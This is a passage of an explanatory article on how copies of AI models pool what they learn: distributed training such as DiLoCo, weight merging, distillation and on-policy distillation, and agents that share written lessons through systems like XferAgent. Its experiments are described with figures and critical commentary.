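3. The system averages the changes θₖ − θ over all the copies.
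4. It treats this average as if it were a gradient and updates θ, adding momentum, which means that part of the previous rounds' movement carries over.

With H = 1 and plain gradient descent in both places, this is data-parallel training. Without momentum, it is federated averaging.

Douillard and colleagues tested eight copies of a model with 150 million weights, giving each a different kind of web text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02 while sending 500 times less data than eight copies that averaged their gradients after every step, which reached 15.30. An open-source replication, *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), got 13.73 with DiLoCo and 13.68 with gradient averaging. The amount of data sent is therefore a poor measure of learning, since cutting it by 99.8% made little difference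 to perplexity.

When a single copy trained for eight times as many steps, using as much data and computation as the eight copies together, it reached a perplexity of 14.72, better than DiLoCo's, but took eight times as long. Pooling saves time, though a model trained on everything in sequence can learn more from the same data. Adding more copies also eventually stopped helping. Sixteen copies reached 14.91, while 64 copies processed four times as much text and reached 14.96.

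### Larger models and more copies

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, held the total amount of data fixed, so extra copies only divided it up. Using eight copies made the loss 3.9% higher than data-parallel training for a model with 35 million weights, but only 1.1% higher for one with 2.4 billion. With two copies, the largest model did slightly better than with data-parallel training. Some of DiLoCo's success comes from its extra momentum step rather than from pooling, since even with one copy that step improved on ordinary training at every model size. Each increase in the number of copies then made the loss worse.

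The damage is much greater with many copies. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 178 million weights using up to 128 copies, again with fixed total data. At 128 copies, DiLoCo's loss was 16.5% higher than data-parallel training's. They found that a few strong directions dominated the averaged change. Their method, IsoLoCo, gives all directions in each weight matrix equal strength before applying the change, which reduced the gap to 9.7%. In tests with eight copies, weakening the strongest directions produced nearly all of the improvement.

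Other successors deal with practical problems. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), the copies exchange different parts of the model at different times, which reduces the burst of traffic caused by exchanging all their weights at once. They also keep training during each exchange, so they spend less time waiting for it to finish. But the copies still have to stay synchronized, so one broken chip can hold up all of them.

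*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), also from Google DeepMind, removes that requirement. A central program combines whatever updates have arrived, giving more weight to copies that processed more text, and continues without the missing ones. The team simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, so one failed about every 26 seconds. With eight separate copies, 88% of the computing capacity did useful work, compared with 58% for data-parallel training that could shrink around failed chips, and benchmark scores were about the same.

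An accompanying article, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), reports that the team trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions. The connections carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which is within reach of existing links between data centres. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronisation. So copies in different parts of a country can now pool what they learn at a useful scale, as long as they belong to one planned training run.

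Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, used eight copies to train a small chatbot with about 550 million weights. After the later training stages, which teach a model to hold conversations and answer questions, the chatbot got 24% of a set of easy multiple-choice science questions right, about the same as guessing. The version trained in the standard way got 44%. Switching to standard training for the later stages didn't help. Acker and colleagues concluded that training the copies apart had irreversibly damaged the model's representations.

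That conclusion is probably too general. Their DiLoCo model already had a loss 0.15 to 0.20 higher before the later stages began. Charles and colleagues found a gap of only 0.045 at the same size and with the same number of copies, although they used different data and more frequent exchanges. This suggests that the problem was in the settings or the implementation. The Decoupled DiLoCo team also reports that its method does not hinder later training. Still, the failure shows that models with modestly different losses can differ greatly in what they can learn next.

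### Merging specialists

Copies can also train apart until each has a different skill, and then combine only once. In the simplest version, task arithmetic, someone starts with a model with weights θ₀ and trains separate copies on, say, law, medicine and programming. The merged model is

θ = θ₀ + λ · Σₜ (θₜ − θ₀)

where θₜ are the weights of specialist t and λ sets how strongly to apply the changes. As Horoi and colleagues point out, a round of DiLoCo without momentum has the same form. DiLoCo merges many times after short periods of training on one task, while model merging usually happens once, after long training on different tasks.

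Averaging the copies' weights requires that they start from the same model. Suppose one network detects ears with its first neuron and wheels with its second, and another, trained from different random weights, does the reverse. Both work, but averaging them gives two neurons that each respond weakly to ears and wheels. In copies trained from the same model, corresponding neurons usually still detect the same things, so the averaged network still works. Models that differ more have to learn from each other's outputs instead.

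Even when specialists start from the same model, their changes can interfere with one another. If three of them change the same weight by +0.6, −0.5 and +0.2, the average is +0.1, which nearly erases the two largest changes. A method called TIES first drops small changes. For each weight, it then adds up the positive and negative changes separately and averages only the changes on the side with the larger total size. If all three changes are large enough to keep, the result is +0.4, which preserves more of the first specialist's change but discards the second's. Another method, DARE, randomly drops some of each specialist's changes and enlarges the rest to compensate.

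These methods reduce interference but don't remove it. A merged model often does better across all the tasks than any single specialist, but worse than each specialist on its own task. This loss grows with the number of specialists and with how long they trained. It limits how well copies can each study a different subject and all end up knowing every subject, as Hinton describes. This approach works best when the copies combine their changes often.

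### Do released models learn from one another?

A model that keeps learning after its main training also has to avoid forgetting. If the new data are all about medicine, the gradient contains no information about how a change affects the model's ability to program, so training can overwrite weights it needs for programming. Averaging many copies doesn't prevent this if they all study medicine. Mixing in old data helps but takes more computation. Another approach is to leave the original weights alone and train a small addition. *Unlocking [CLS] Features for Continual Post-Training* does this with image models and describes the trade-off as one between stability and plasticity, since a model that changes easily also forgets easily.

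Released language models do not generally share lessons by averaging weight changes, because their weights stay fixed during use. Instead, the software puts a user's facts and corrections in the model's prompt, as Hernández-Lobato (2026) notes in *Infinite-Parameter LLMs*. In January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told Axios that Google was looking into models that keep learning during use (*Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*). Companies may have unpublished systems that do this, but in November researchers still described frozen weights as the normal practice.

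Hinton's statement that all copies know what one has learned is true of copies within a training run, but not of chatbot copies talking to different users. A company can collect conversations and train the next version on them, which pools the lessons much later and in one place.

Research is moving towards models that change after release. Hernández-Lobato proposes a second network that would turn information from a conversation into temporary changes to the model's weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights, a set of graded answers and the ability to run itself. The model found a cause of its errors and edited the weights responsible without gradient training, which raised its accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 percentage points. A 2-billion-weight model made no edit.

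That experiment improved one copy at a time. If thousands of released copies each edited their own weights, a company would have to merge changes made for many different purposes, and those are the changes that interfere with each other most. It would also need a way to tell good changes from bad ones, because users' corrections aren't reliably graded. The problem is easier for robot fleets that practise one task, since all their experience serves the same goal and operators label each attempt.

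## How does one model learn from another's outputs?

Models whose weights can't be averaged can still learn from each other by distillation, because the student model needs only the teacher model's outputs. A company can use distillation to train a small, cheap model to imitate a large, expensive one. Anyone who can buy a model's answers can also try to copy some of its abilities this way, which has led to disputes.

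### Softened probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, described the standard way for one model to learn from another's outputs. A label gives only the right answer, but a trained classifier outputs a probability for every answer, and the probabilities of the wrong answers are informative too. In their example, a network will hardly ever mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is still far more likely to do that than to mistake a BMW for a carrot.

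These probabilities are often too small to affect training. A handwritten 2 might get a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, while for another 2 it's the other way round. The difference shows which 2s look like 3s, but numbers this small barely change the loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the scores z by a temperature T before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

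Suppose the teacher gives a photo scores of 5 for "cat", 3 for "fox" and 0 for "rabbit". At temperature 1, the probabilities are about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01. At temperature 4, they are about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.15. The order is the same, but "rabbit" now makes up 15% of the target instead of less than 1%. From one photo, the student learns that this cat looks quite like a fox and a little like a rabbit. (DINO's sharpening does the opposite, making its teacher's probabilities more extreme.)

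The student's loss combines the true label with the teacher's softened probabilities:

loss = (1 − α) · [−log q(correct answer)] + α · T² · [−Σᵢ pᵢ · log qᵢ]

The student's probabilities are q, computed at temperature 1 in the first bracket and at temperature T in the second. The setting α determines how much the teacher counts, and Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results by giving the labels much less weight than the teacher. The gradient from the second bracket shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T², so without the factor T², raising the temperature would also reduce the teacher's influence. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

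A large network made 67 errors on 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. A smaller one made 146 errors when it learned from labels alone and 74 when it also learned from the large network at temperature 20. Hinton and colleagues then trained the smaller network again with the large network's help, but removed every 3 from its training images. It missed 133 of the 1,010 3s in the test. After they raised a single number that sets how readily the network answers "3", it got 98.6% of them right. They chose that number using the test images, which makes the result look somewhat better than it should. Still, the smaller network had learned what a 3 looks like only from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for other digits.

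Similarity between answers probably doesn't explain the whole gain. The network with 146 errors was trained without any of the usual safeguards against memorising the training data, and the teacher's targets can act as one. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that soft targets also make the gradient less noisy and the student's confidence more accurate. If 70% of blurry photos of a certain kind show cats, then 0.7 is a better target for each photo than a label of "cat" or "not cat". The best teacher is therefore the one whose probabilities are closest to the true ones, which may not be the one that gives the most right answers.

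### Distilling a language model

A language model predicts the next token at every position in a text, so a student can learn from the teacher's probabilities at each one. These probabilities provide a lot of information per token, but the student's developers need access to them. According to *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026), the usual methods also require both models to divide text into the same set of tokens.

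A student model can learn from just the text of a teacher model's answers, which often includes the teacher's reasoning. If the teacher samples many answers from its own probabilities, each token appears about as often as its probability implies, so this method has the same training target as using the probabilities directly but requires more text.

Both methods train the student on text that the teacher wrote, but in use the student continues from its own text. If one in every 1,000 tokens the student writes is a mistake the teacher would never make, a 2,000-token answer has an 86% chance of containing at least one. After such a mistake, the student is continuing a kind of text that its training never included, so it is more likely to make another. Robots that learn only from demonstrations have the same problem.

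*Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with a teacher of 7 billion weights and a student of 3 billion. The teacher solved 69.4% of 500 competition mathematics problems. A student trained on the teacher's correct solutions solved 58.0%, slightly fewer than the 60.2% it had solved before this training when given the same detailed instructions as the teacher. A student also trained on its own attempts solved 62.8%. On easier word problems, the two kinds of training gave almost the same score, perhaps because short solutions leave less room to drift.

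The same study also found a fix that takes less compute and needs no attempts by the student. It keeps the teacher's solutions but multiplies each token's gradient by p/(p + q), where p is the student's probability for that token and q is the teacher's. A token that the student would hardly ever write then has little effect on training. This raised the score on the competition problems from 58.0% to 62.6% but didn't help on the word problems.

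### Grading the student's own attempts

On-policy distillation deals with the mismatch directly, by training the student on text it has written itself. It repeats four steps:

1. The student writes an answer.
2. The teacher processes that answer and computes, for each token, the probability it would have given to that token after the same preceding text.
3. The software gives each token a penalty, log p − log q, where p is the student's probability and q the teacher's.
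4. Training makes tokens with a high penalty less likely and tokens with a negative penalty more likely.

Suppose the student gives "so" and "but" a 50% chance each of being the next word, while the teacher gives "so" 5% and "but" 95%. The student's penalty is log(0.5/0.05), or 2.3, for writing "so" and log(0.5/0.95), or −0.64, for writing "but". The average penalty, 0.83, is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero only when the two sets are identical.

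"Reverse" means that the average uses the student's probabilities as weights instead of the teacher's. The choice matters when the student is too small to match the teacher exactly. Weighting by the teacher's probabilities penalizes the student most for giving low probability to answers the teacher might write, so the student spreads its probability widely. Weighting by the student's own probabilities penalizes it most for producing answers the teacher is unlikely to write, so it concentrates on fewer answers to which the teacher gives high probability.

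*On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a student model's answer to a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero because the ice melts, but the student treated the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher model gave the highest penalties to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer got almost no penalty because it followed predictably from the earlier tokens. The article compares this method to a chess coach who grades each of your moves. Watching a grandmaster, by contrast, shows you excellent moves in positions you will rarely reach, and playing without a coach tells you only whether you won.

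In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems and a verifier scores each complete attempt. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares this method with on-policy distillation, starting both from the same model of 8 billion weights, which had already trained on a teacher model's written answers. That model scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% and took 1,800 GPU hours. By April 2026, several large developers were using on-policy distillation.

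On-policy distillation can also restore skills that a model has lost. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of internal company documents and ordinary chats. Its score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. The company then trained it on prompts unrelated to the documents, with the original model as the teacher. Its instruction-following score recovered to 83%, and its score on the documents rose further, to 41%. Developers have also used on-policy distillation to combine specialist models without merging their weights, as with the coding model KAT-Coder-V2, which was trained from five specialists.

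The method has its own mismatch, since the teacher has to judge text it would not have written. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) cut off a student's long answers at various points and let the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens of the student's text, the teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's. After 16,000 tokens, it was only 2 points higher. Training worked best when answers were limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens, and became unstable at 10,000 and 15,000. This is a problem for distilling agents that work for hours, because most of their work comes after the point where the teacher's grades become unreliable.

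### When is distillation worth the cost?

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained language models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights, on up to 512 billion tokens, to find out how good a student a given budget can produce. Their students learned only from the teacher's probabilities and not from the actual next tokens. The student's loss on ordinary text followed this formula to within about 1%:

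L_S = L_T + M · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

M = L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T / (d · L₀))^(1/f)]^(−c₁·f)

L_T is the teacher's loss, N the student's number of weights, D the number of tokens it trains on, and L₀ the loss the student would reach without a teacher. The other letters are positive constants fitted to the results. The bracket in the first line shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer, so a very capable student ends up with the same loss as its teacher. (The formula never gives a student a lower loss than its teacher, although this did happen in some runs.)

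In the formula, the teacher's size and training data matter only through its loss, L_T, so a small teacher trained for a long time is as good as a large one trained briefly if their losses are equal. M increases as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. Lowering L_T helps the student at first, but eventually the increase in M outweighs the benefit and the student gets worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

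Student models trained on a modest amount of text did better with a teacher model than without one. Given enough text, students trained without a teacher always did at least as well, though larger students needed more text to reach that point. A student that only imitates its teacher is limited by the teacher's errors. Learning from real text removes that limit, so that only the student's size limits it.

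Whether distillation is worthwhile also depends on how much computation the teacher requires and how many students share it. Processing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per weight, and training on it takes three times as many. If training a student with 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens counts as 1 unit of computation, running a teacher with 8 billion weights over the same text takes another 2.7 units. If the teacher first has to train on 160 billion tokens, that adds 12.8. For a single student, those 15.5 units would be better used to train the student itself for longer, and Busbridge and colleagues found that this holds whenever a teacher has to be trained for just one student. If a company stores the teacher's outputs and uses them for 20 students, each student's share falls to about 0.8 units. So distillation makes sense when a teacher already exists or will serve many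 students or other purposes, and when the student's own training doesn't use too much computation.

### Does the teacher have to be strong?

In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (May 2026), Lu and Liu tested the common assumption that a stronger teacher produces a better student. They trained 24 teachers, combining four sizes (0.7 to 8 billion weights) with six amounts of training text (10 to 300 billion tokens). Each teacher then taught a student with 1.7 billion weights on 50 billion tokens. Unlike Busbridge and colleagues, they mixed the teacher's probabilities with the actual next tokens and tried six values of α for every teacher.

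Without a teacher, the student's perplexity on text like its training data was 12.2. The table shows how much six of the teachers improved the student's results, as a percentage of its results without a teacher. "Other text" covers 11 collections such as news, code and legal documents, and the last column covers 15 benchmarks.

| Teacher's weights and training tokens | Teacher's perplexity | Gain on similar text | Gain on other text | Gain on benchmarks |
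|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion, 30 billion | 16.3 | −1.2% | −0.5% | +1.3% |
| 0.7 billion, 300 billion | 12.5 | +0.9% | +4.4% | +1.5% |
| 1.7 billion, 50 billion | 12.1 | +1.0% | +3.5% | +1.5% |
| 1.7 billion, 300 billion | 10.2 | +3.3% | +7.6% | +4.3% |
| 8 billion, 30 billion | 10.0 | +3.2% | +5.4% | +4.3% |
| 8 billion, 300 billion | 6.8 | +4.0% | +7.2% | +2.8% |

A teacher slightly weaker than the student (second row) improved all three results, as did one that differed from the student only in its random seed (third row). The strongest teacher improved benchmarks less than a teacher of the student's size that had trained for longer. There is less evidence that very weak teachers help. Lu and Liu emphasize the 1.3% gain in the first row, but that teacher made both text measures worse, and picking the best of six settings for each result tends to make small gains look larger.

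These findings conflict with the scaling law less than they seem to. The law describes loss on similar text, where Lu and Liu agree that the teacher's loss largely determines the gain, whatever the teacher's size. In the fourth and fifth rows, two teachers with nearly the same perplexity gave nearly the same gain on similar text, even though one is almost five times as large. On other text, the smaller teacher gave the larger gain. It had processed ten times as many tokens, and Lu and Liu think this broader coverage helped. The law also predicts that very strong teachers can do harm because of the capacity gap.

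Busbridge and colleagues found that adding the real next tokens to the loss made no significant difference, while Lu and Liu generally found that it helped. The choice of teachers may partly explain this disagreement. In Lu and Liu's experiments, the best setting relied mostly on the real text when the teacher was weak and mostly on the teacher when it was strong.

In Lu and Liu's baselines, training a model of the student's size on 80 billion tokens instead of 50 billion, with no teacher, raised its average benchmark score from 40.1% to 41.9%. That is a relative gain of about 4.5%, roughly what the best teachers achieved. Training on the extra text takes 0.6 times as much compute as the original training, while just running the teacher with 8 billion weights takes about 1.6 times as much. Running a teacher the size of the student takes only 0.3 times as much, so it can be worth using if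 someone else has already trained it. A large teacher would still be useful to a developer who had run out of good text.

Compatibility matters in on-policy distillation too. Li and colleagues trained a student model with 1.5 billion weights using two different teachers. One was a copy of the student that had since improved through reinforcement learning, and the student closed more than 80% of the gap to it. The other had 7 billion weights and scored slightly higher than the improved copy, but it had been through the same training as the student, and the student learned nothing from it. When the larger model taught the improved copy, the copy lost almost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning.

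Li and colleagues conclude that a teacher must reason in a similar way to the student and must also have learned something the student hasn't. This explanation is less certain than the result itself. When the student gave one correct and one incorrect answer, the unsuccessful teacher gave the correct one a better average grade about three times in four, as often as the successful teacher did. Its grades therefore contained useful information that the training somehow didn't use. The experiments also covered only mathematics and small models. When a student and teacher reason differently, training the student on the teacher's written answers before using the teacher's grades seems to help, and Qwen3's developers also used this order.

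### Copying a reasoning model or training one

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares two ways to train a smaller model, with 32 billion weights, to reason well. One version was trained by reinforcement learning, and the other was distilled, meaning it was trained only on solutions written by R1. According to *Scale or Reason?* (2025), the distilled version averaged 71.55 across the benchmarks, compared with 58.45 for the other. Many developers concluded that small models should be trained on the outputs of large ones instead of by reinforcement learning.

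Later comparisons have made the gap look less general. The French company Mistral ran a similar test on a model with 24 billion weights, which scored 60.71 with distillation and 58.91 without. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two methods on the base model that DeepSeek used. A newer reinforcement learning recipe called DAPO averaged 93.6% on three mathematics tests, ahead of the model distilled from R1 at 91.4%. Another recipe, which probably used problems that were too easy, reached only 85.1%. The top scores are close to the maximum, so these tests don't show which method is better on hard problems. But they do suggest that part of DeepSeek's gap came from how it did the reinforcement learning.

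DeepSeek's comparison also leaves out the computation used to train R1. To compare finding a skill with copying it, Thinking Machines improved a model with 70 steps of reinforcement learning, then distilled the result back into the original model. The copy matched the improved model in fewer than 10 steps, using between a fiftieth and a hundredth of the computation. The company's interpretation is that reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to search for a strategy that works, and distillation skips the search. A model still has to find the strategy before another can copy it. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) reports that its largest model needed reinforcement learning of its own to surpass its teacher, R1.

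### Sounding like the teacher

A student can also learn to sound like its teacher without becoming as capable. In 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters were impressed at first, but the models had gained little on tasks that the training answers didn't cover. Thinking Machines says such students pick up the teacher's style and confidence but not necessarily its accuracy.

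A model can still pick up another's style without gaining any ability, and it can also pick up traits that nobody meant to pass on. In LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026), a student model learned from its teacher to reason more briefly while its performance stayed the same, which was all the developers wanted.

Newer evidence shows that students can gain real ability as well. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. This separates gains in ability from gains in consistency, since a model that has only become more consistent will do better on its first attempt but won't solve more problems in total. A model distilled from R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, which would not have happened if it had only learned to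 sound like R1.

Qwen3's developers report a similar finding. With 64 attempts per problem, on-policy distillation raised the share of problems solved from 90.0% to 93.3% on one year's AIME and from 83.3% to 86.7% on the next year's, while reinforcement learning raised neither. This is weak evidence, because each test has 30 problems and each gain is therefore only one extra problem solved.

A model's style is hard to separate from its reasoning ability. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a model trained on a small number of teacher solutions used many more humanlike phrases and logical connecting words than one trained by reinforcement learning. It also tried more approaches to problems and kept better track of its own reasoning. A phrase like "let me check that" can affect reasoning as well as style, because a model that writes it partway through a solution is then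 likely to write out a check, and may find an error.

This may be why the 2023 result doesn't carry over to reasoning. A short answer to a factual question gives one fact but no method for finding others, so a student that copies it learns to answer confidently whether or not it has the facts. A worked solution contains steps that also apply to other problems. In one of Thinking Machines' experiments, a student practised on a single mathematics problem, with the teacher grading 5,120 attempts at it, and came close to the teacher's score on the whole AIME. The student probably already had most of the knowledge and learned how to use it, since it can't have learned much mathematics from one problem. Learning this would have been easier because the teacher was an improved version of the same base model.

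On-policy distillation is poorly suited to teaching the student new facts, because it can only adjust the probabilities of things the student sometimes writes. A model that has never processed a company's documents will almost never write what they contain, so Thinking Machines trained its model on the documents before using the teacher.

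## How do AI agents pass on experience as text?

When new information fits in a few sentences, software can put it in a language model's prompt instead of training the model on it. The model's output depends on its prompt as well as its weights, so an agent can learn from experience without changing its weights.

After the agent finishes a task, the model writes a lesson, such as a method that worked or a mistake to avoid, and the software saves it. When a new task arrives, the software searches for lessons that might help and adds them to the prompt. To find them, it usually uses a neural network to turn each text into a vector, then picks the lessons whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the task's. Under Ren and colleagues' definition, this is self-improvement because the lesson makes a lasting change to the scaffold around the model. If several agents share their saved lessons,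 they also learn from one another.

### From one agent's notes to a shared library

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) used written notes to help an agent retry the same task. Its main test, ALFWorld, describes a household in text and sets tasks such as chilling a tomato in the fridge. If the agent kept repeating an action or took more than 30 steps, the software stopped it and the model wrote a note about what had gone wrong. The agent then started again with its last three notes in the prompt. Over repeated attempts it completed 130 of 134 tasks. An agent that retried without notes stopped improving after six or seven attempts.

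Those notes were only for retrying one task. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) applied lessons to new tasks. Its model compared failed and successful attempts at the same task, looked for habits common to successes at different tasks, and kept a list of general rules. Each new rule started with a count of two. The model could raise the count by upvoting or editing the rule and lower it by downvoting, and a rule was removed when its count reached zero. Zhao and colleagues avoided retraining partly because it can make a model worse at other tasks, and partly because outsiders couldn't change the weights of models like GPT-4.

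Unlike ExpeL, which had a separate practice stage, the agent in *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) learns while it works through a stream of tasks, with a language model judging whether each attempt succeeded. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, memory raised the agent's success rate on WebArena, a set of tasks on websites, from 40.5% to 48.8% and reduced the average number of steps from 9.7 to 8.3. On the shopping tasks, adding lessons from failures to those from successes raised the success rate from 46.5% to 49.7%. The judge was right only 72.7% of the time on these tasks, but simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% led to similar success rates.

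Tang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Agent KB*, built a store of experience that agents running different software can share. The agent attempts a task, two helper agents retrieve stored experience and write feedback without knowing whether the attempt succeeded, and the agent tries again. The test used 165 questions from GAIA, which take several steps and need tools such as a web browser. An agent running on GPT-4.1 scored 55.2% without the system and 61.2% with it, but it had only one attempt without the system, so part of the gain could come from trying again. With retrieval switched off, the system scored 57.6%, which suggests that stored experience accounted for about 3.6 of the 6 points. The full system corrected 25 errors and made 15 new ones. Some of these changes were probably chance, since the agent on its own solved 11 questions on a second attempt that it had missed on the first.

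A shared store can also merge lessons. *Federation over Text* (Yao, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) models its method on federated averaging, but agents share text instead of weight changes. Each agent works on its own task and sends a server a summary of the techniques it used. A model on the server groups related summaries, combines them into a library of general insights and sends it to every agent. A library built from 23 everyday office and research tasks raised success on other tasks in the same benchmark from 84.7% to 92.2%. Giving agents all the summaries unmerged lowered success to 76.9%. Merging each agent's summaries separately gave 77.4%, so combining lessons from different agents was important.

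Microsoft's *EvoLib*, an article about the company's own system, argues that "memory alone is not learning", because an archive of past attempts can grow without becoming more useful. Xu, Sordoni and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library*, explain how EvoLib estimates the usefulness of each entry. For each task where an entry was in some of the prompts, it computes

gain = log(average score with the entry) − log(average score without it)

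If attempts at a problem average 0.6 with the entry and 0.5 without it, the gain is 0.18. Entries with a higher average gain over many tasks are included in more prompts. The library holds both lessons and reusable solutions, and the solutions also get credit for the quality of the attempt they came from. EvoLib also merges similar entries, which kept the library below 2,000 entries after 5,000 rounds, versus more than 4,000 without merging.

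On problems from a mathematics competition, EvoLib scored 77.4%, compared with 57.0% for a single attempt. Most of that gain came from making more attempts, since choosing the best of many independent attempts at the same cost reached 74.2%. A set of planning tasks, each attempted only once, provides better evidence of learning across tasks. EvoLib raised the success rate on these from 62.8% to 72.8%, while ReasoningBank's method gave no improvement.

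### How XferAgent chooses lessons

Agents with different tools and tasks write lessons that overlap, conflict or don't apply to one another. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *XferAgent*, try to solve this problem with a system that works in five steps:

1. When an agent finishes a task, a model turns the attempt into a lesson. A success becomes a strategy to reuse, and a failure becomes a strategy to avoid or a check to make. The agent keeps a detailed version and sends the shared store one without the question, the answer or the full record of the attempt.
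2. The software compares the new lesson with shared lessons of the same type. If only one is similar enough, it merges the two. If several are, it merges the new lesson with the closest only when that one is clearly closer than the next. Otherwise it keeps the new lesson separate.
3. For a new task, the software finds the shared lessons that best match the description. It then follows links from these to related lessons, which may be relevant even if they don't resemble the description. It selects a connected group based on relevance, other agents' past results and the number of other agents that contributed each lesson.
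4. It combines this group with the agent's own lessons and puts the best few in the prompt.
5. After the task has a grade, the software updates the record of every lesson that was in the prompt, and the attempt becomes a new lesson.

The score for past results is

score = (z + κ · u₀) / (n + κ)

where n is the number of tasks in which other agents had the lesson in their prompt, and z is the total of their grades on those tasks. The starting guess u₀ counts as much as κ tasks. On ALFWorld, u₀ was 0.5 and κ was 2. A lesson that was present for three successes and no failures then scores 4/5, or 0.8, while one that was present for 27 successes in 30 tasks scores 28/32, or 0.875. A short run of good luck therefore doesn't outrank a long record.

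The agent's own results gradually replace those of other agents. The software applies the same formula to the agent's own n and z, with the shared score in place of u₀. If an agent has failed twice with the lesson that scored 0.8, its own score for that lesson is (0 + 2 × 0.8) / (2 + 2) = 0.4.

One weakness is that every lesson in the prompt gets the same credit for a success, so a useless lesson that happens to accompany easy tasks will get a high score. EvoLib handles this better by comparing attempts with and without an entry, but this usually requires several attempts at the same task.

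### Does it help?

Li and colleagues built each system's memory from GAIA's 165 public validation questions, then froze it and tested the agents on 301 others. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, XferAgent scored 52.2%, compared with 48.2% for the same agent without memory. All five rival memory systems scored lower than the agent without memory, including ReasoningBank at 46.2% and Agent KB at 46.5%. The lowest score was 41.9%.

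The rival systems' results show that adding lessons can make an agent worse. A lesson that doesn't fit the task can mislead the agent, and a capable model may already know most of the general advice. But Li and colleagues had to adapt the rival systems to their test, which may have put those systems at a disadvantage. With the older and weaker Qwen3-Next, four of the five rivals did worse than an agent with no memory, and XferAgent beat that agent by only 2 points.

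XferAgent's 4-point gain amounts to 12 questions out of 301. Li and colleagues also tested the agent on 45 other questions while changing two settings that had no effect on which lessons it received. Its accuracy still ranged from 46.7% to 57.8%, which suggests how much such scores vary by chance. Scores on 301 questions should vary less, but a 4-point gain is still only moderate evidence that the method works.

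When Li and colleagues limited the agents to their own lessons, accuracy fell to 46.8%. With only shared lessons, it was 50.8%. Other agents' lessons therefore appear to have contributed more than an agent's own, although the paper describes an agent's own lessons as contributing more. Ignoring past results when ranking lessons lowered accuracy to 48.2%, the same as having no memory.

### More agents or more experience?

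In another experiment, XferAgent pooled lessons from two, four or eight agents that ran on two different software frameworks. The same agent then answered 60 new questions each time. Its average accuracy rose from 40.4% with two contributors to 47.2% with four and 55.0% with eight.

Each contributor had learned from 20 questions, drawn at random from a set of 105. Going from two contributors to eight therefore raised the number of attempts behind the lessons from 40 to 160, and the number of different questions covered from about 36 to about 86 on average. A single agent that had made 160 attempts might have produced an equally good store. The experiment with 96 robots had the same problem.

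The average also weights GAIA's three difficulty levels equally, although only 13 of the 60 questions were at the hardest level. Accuracy at that level rose from 15.4% to 30.8%, which is two more correct answers. Those two answers account for about 5 points of the average's 14.6-point gain.

Li and colleagues also had agents work through the 165 validation questions three times, updating their lessons after each question was graded. The share of questions solved rose from 56.4% after the first pass to 67.9% after the second and 74.5% after the third. This share could never fall, because a question counted as solved if the agent had answered it correctly in any pass so far. The lessons could also come from earlier attempts at the same question.

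Repeated attempts can raise scores even without stored experience. On the same 165 questions, Tang and colleagues' plain GPT-4.1 agent solved 55.2% with one attempt, 61.8% with two and 68.5% with three, counting a question as solved if any attempt was right. That is a rise of 13 points, compared with XferAgent's 18. The models and software differ, so the 5-point difference doesn't measure what the lessons added. A test of whether agents are improving in general would need new questions of similar difficulty on each pass, and a comparison agent without memory that gets the same number of attempts.

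### Agents exchanging advice in public

Some agents already exchange advice outside experiments. Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. For *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* (2026), Chen, Guan and colleagues followed it and several similar platforms for a month. By the end of that month, Moltbook had more than 167,000 registered agents.

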